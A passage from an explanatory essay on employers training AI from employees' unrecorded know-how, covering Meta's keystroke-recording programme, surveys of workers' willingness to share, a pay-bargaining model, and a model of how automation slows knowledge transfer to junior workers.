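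La Nación also suggests having experts grade the AI's attempts at judgements like these, but they can grade only its judgements in situations that come up in those attempts.

The vibration is a good example of knowledge that nobody had recorded. But it is useful on any wall built with porous bricks and mortar, so once Monumental had discovered it, an AI did not need to learn it again at every site.

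### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training AI, according to memos seen by Reuters and described in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Meta called the project the Model Capability Initiative. The software also took occasional screenshots for context, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), and one memo said employees could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work". The recording covered hundreds of websites, including Google, GitHub and Slack, and RTÉ reported at the time that US staff could not opt out.

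A spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that agents meant to use computers need "real examples of how people actually use them", such as clicking buttons and navigating menus. Such recordings could capture steps that a finished document doesn't show. A log of clicks at Epoch AI, for example, would include the staff's workaround for putting tables on Substack, even if nobody had written it down, but it would miss a question that someone asked across the desk.

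Menus and buttons work much the same way at every company, so Meta's stated aim was mostly to teach a general skill. But the recordings would also capture many of Meta's own habits.

RTÉ reported that several employees called the programme "dystopian" in internal messages. Meta said it would not use the data to assess performance. That may have eased worries about looking slow, but not about being replaced. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* noted that the recording started just before reports of layoffs.

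### What workers think they know

For *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers in early 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They asked how much expertise workers had, in nine areas of work, that the employer's documents and training materials don't contain and that the employer might lose if the worker left. In client interaction, communication, project management and data analysis, more than 80 per cent of workers said they had "some" or "a lot" of such expertise, and at least 40 per cent said "a lot". Fifty-nine per cent had work-relevant information in private emails or chats, and 60 per cent had some in the history of a personal AI account.

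These answers fit step 2 of the argument, that most of the details work depends on are unrecorded, but they are workers' opinions of themselves, and nobody checked what the employers would lose. Communication skills are also useful in any firm, so not all of this expertise is contextual knowledge. Nearly three-quarters of the sample managed somebody, and managers may have more unwritten knowledge than other employees. On the other hand, the survey could not count anything that workers didn't know they knew, like the bricklayers' vibration.

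Cullen and colleagues then tested whether people become less willing to share information when they learn what their employer might do with it. Each participant watched one of two short videos about AI doing office work, only one of which explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees. Workers who saw that explanation scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness to share, which covered requests such as giving a recorded demonstration, documenting their work and accepting more monitoring. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

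*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a later version of the study, which offered 971 people on Prolific a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Forty-one per cent of those who had seen the explanation about AI training turned the money down, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This is better evidence than people telling a researcher they would refuse, because refusing cost them $10. But they were refusing to sell survey answers to researchers, and might act differently towards an employer who could dismiss them.

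In the 2025 version, which included a similar request without a bonus, the explanation made people only about 3 per cent less willing. One possible reason for the difference is that the later video mentioned that AI could learn from participants' own survey answers.

### What a worker can actually hide

Participants in the later study believed they could substantially control what their employers saw, for example by writing less down or keeping conversations off monitored channels. Their actual control must depend on the kind of knowledge.

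Once an employer records the work itself, tacit knowledge may be harder to withhold than a simple fact, even though the fact is much easier to explain. The accounts clerk can simply never mention the double-billing supplier, but her ability to spot a bad invoice is harder to hide. If the software logs which invoices she sets aside, she would have to let some bad ones through to keep that skill out of the record. A bricklayer can refuse to be filmed, but he can't choose to leave out the vibration, because he doesn't know about it.

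Employers can learn some facts even when employees withhold them. Celonis, a German software company, analyses data from firms' systems to find out how processes such as invoicing really work, and this kind of analysis might find the duplicate invoices without the clerk's help.

People also seem to object more to AI using their knowledge than to colleagues using it. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals each did a simulated task from their own occupation, such as dealing with an employee's confidential complaint about a manager. Software turned each person's work, written reasoning and chats with simulated colleagues into a guide that others could reuse. People were less likely to allow this if AI systems would use the guide than if human professionals would. Those who allowed AI to use it held back their conversations more often than their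 finished work or reasoning, partly because the conversations contained sensitive information.

That is awkward for developers, since the call-centre assistant learned mainly from conversations. Participants also expected to be more willing to share with AI if they kept some control and got credit. The study was small, though, and nobody's actual job was at stake.

### A clerk decides whether to share

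Knowledge that nobody else has makes a worker hard to replace, and part of her pay reflects this. Cullen and colleagues describe the problem with a two-period model. In the first period, a worker decides how much to reveal, and the firm trains an AI on it. In the second, she and the firm bargain over her pay again. Her new pay is

s × (V − A),

where V is the value of her work, A is the value of what the AI could produce without her, and s is the share of the difference that she can bargain for. If A is larger than V, she gets nothing.

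Suppose the clerk's work is worth $100,000 a year and her share is 60 per cent. If she reveals everything she knows, the AI could produce $40,000 of that value without her. If she keeps the most useful facts to herself, it could produce only $10,000. She counts the effort of hiding them and the risk of being noticed as a cost of $10,000.

| | What the AI could produce without her | Her pay next year | Cost of hiding | What she is left with |
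|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no AI | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| She shares everything | $40,000 | $36,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| She hides the most useful facts | $10,000 | $54,000 | $10,000 | $44,000 |

The clerk is $8,000 better off if she hides what she knows. The firm would save $18,000 on her pay if she shared it, so a bonus for sharing of between $8,000 and $18,000 would make both of them better off. In this example, the AI only makes it easier for the firm to manage without her and doesn't make her more productive. If it also helped weaker colleagues, the firm could afford to pay her more.

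In the model, two things prevent the deal. The firm can't tell how much she knows, so she could take the bonus and reveal only half of what she knows. And neither side can make a binding promise about next year. If the firm offered to keep her pay at $60,000 instead of giving her a bonus, she would have to trust it to do so once it needed her less.

Her age matters too. A clerk who is retiring in December has no future pay to protect, so she may as well share everything and avoid the trouble of hiding it. A clerk with thirty years of work ahead would want far more than $8,000. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who made time studies of factory work famous, complained of similar behaviour more than a century ago. Workers deliberately worked slowly because they expected that if managers found out they could go faster, they would demand the faster pace without raising pay to match.

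Workers seem to consider their long-term prospects when deciding whether to use AI. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a survey of nearly 2,000 US citizens, whose decisions to use AI at work depended more on whether they thought it would teach them something useful for their careers than on its effect on their current productivity.

### Selling knowledge alone or together

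US law generally gives an employer the rights to what employees produce at work. Cullen and colleagues asked workers who had seen the explanation what they thought of three alternatives. The most popular, which about 70 per cent liked, was to give each person the right to sell her own work data. Most of the workers would not have taken a pay cut to get a policy they favoured.

The model suggests that this right could disappoint them. Suppose two clerks know exactly the same things. If the first refuses to sell her records, the firm can train the AI on the second's, and the AI can still produce $40,000 of the first clerk's work. The same is true if the second refuses, so neither can get anything for her records, and both end up on $36,000. If they bargain together, and the firm can use neither set of records without an agreement, each keeps her $60,000.

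Two clerks who dealt with different suppliers would be in a stronger position, since neither could provide what the other knew. Contextual knowledge may therefore be worth more to an individual seller than general skill, as long as nobody else at the firm has it.

Collective bargaining has its own difficulties, and the model leaves out disagreements among workers. Workers have at least one precedent in the contract the US actors' union won in 2023, which stops studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

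### Taking knowledge back

A worker's decision to share knowledge may be hard to reverse. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows the case of a support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship. The firm logs both replies, and a quality team approves hers as an example for the assistant to look up. Developers then use the pair to train an adapter for the model, and later build the adapter into a new assistant. If the worker leaves, she keeps her judgement but loses access to the assistant, which the firm continues to use.

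The firm could delete the example if it had kept a record of who contributed it and where the copies went. But it can't separate her contribution from the rest of the adapter, so it would have to delete the whole adapter, including anything learned from her colleagues. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend that firms record the source of each item when they save it, store a worker's general methods separately from confidential client information, and agree in advance on what happens when she leaves.

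This gives the clerk a reason to prefer notes to training. If the firm keeps her rule about small suppliers in a labelled note, it can promise to delete the note when she leaves, and then do so. It can't credibly promise to remove a rule it has trained into a model's weights.

### Juniors who pay with their work

Older workers also pass tacit knowledge to younger ones, and AI could interfere with this even if nobody records anything. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models the problem with people who work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill. To produce anything, an expert needs novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do, and those novices acquire exactly that expert's skill.

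Novices would therefore pay a lot to work with the best experts. But they have no savings, and a bank won't lend against knowledge that it can neither verify nor repossess. They can pay only by working for less, and their wages can't fall below zero. Even for no pay, more novices want to join the top experts than those experts can take. Ide thinks this helps explain why junior bankers accept such long hours and why the consultancy McKinsey takes only 0.6 per cent of applicants, though he grants that firms also select for ability.

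The economy grows because each expert trains more than one novice. The best methods spread, and the least skilled experts drop out. In the long run, output grows in each period by the factor

1 + g = (N − I)^θ,

where N is the amount of routine work an expert needs, I is the part that machines do, and θ, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptional skill is more common. N − I is thus the number of novices per expert.

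For one diagram, Ide sets N at 2.7, I at 1 and θ at 0.5, and assumes machines are twice as productive as novices. Each expert then trains 1.7 novices on average, and output grows by about 30 per cent per period. If machines take over another 0.2 units of the routine work, output rises by 22 per cent at once, not counting the cost of the machines. But each expert now trains only 1.5 novices, so growth falls to about 22 per cent per period. By the fourth period after the change, output is about 5 per cent lower than it would have been without the extra automation.

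Every novice in the model still has a job, but the best experts hire fewer of them. The other novices work for weaker experts who previously couldn't hire anyone profitably. These novices learn worse methods, which they later teach to the next generation. This slows the transmission of knowledge but does not stop it. Long-run growth would stop only if automation left each expert with one novice or fewer.

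### When AI could make up for the loss

Automation can also reduce the time an expert spends supervising each project, so she can run more projects and may train more novices in total. In the example, she would need to take on about 13 per cent more projects to train as many as before. Technology that creates new tasks for people also raises growth, because the best experts then need more novices. A tool that just makes novices faster at their existing tasks raises long-run growth only if it lets experts take on more work.

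Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like novices losing places than experts expanding. Several studies have found weaker employment among junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they don't track whom those workers learn from, which the model depends on. The evidence that juniors learn from experienced colleagues is stronger. Ide cites a study of a large US company in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

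In the basic model, people acquire tacit knowledge only by working with an expert. The call-centre assistant is a partial exception, because it seems to have passed on some of the best agents' habits to beginners who had never worked beside them. If recordings could do this in other jobs, a junior who didn't get to work with a top expert would lose less. But the expert would need a reason to let the firm record her. In Ide's model she gets cheap labour in return for teaching, but all she gets from being recorded may be a stronger competitor.

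Recordings also go out of date. If builders switched to a brick that absorbed less mortar, Monumental's film would show how to lay the old brick. Somebody would have to learn to lay the new one by hand before anyone could record anything useful.
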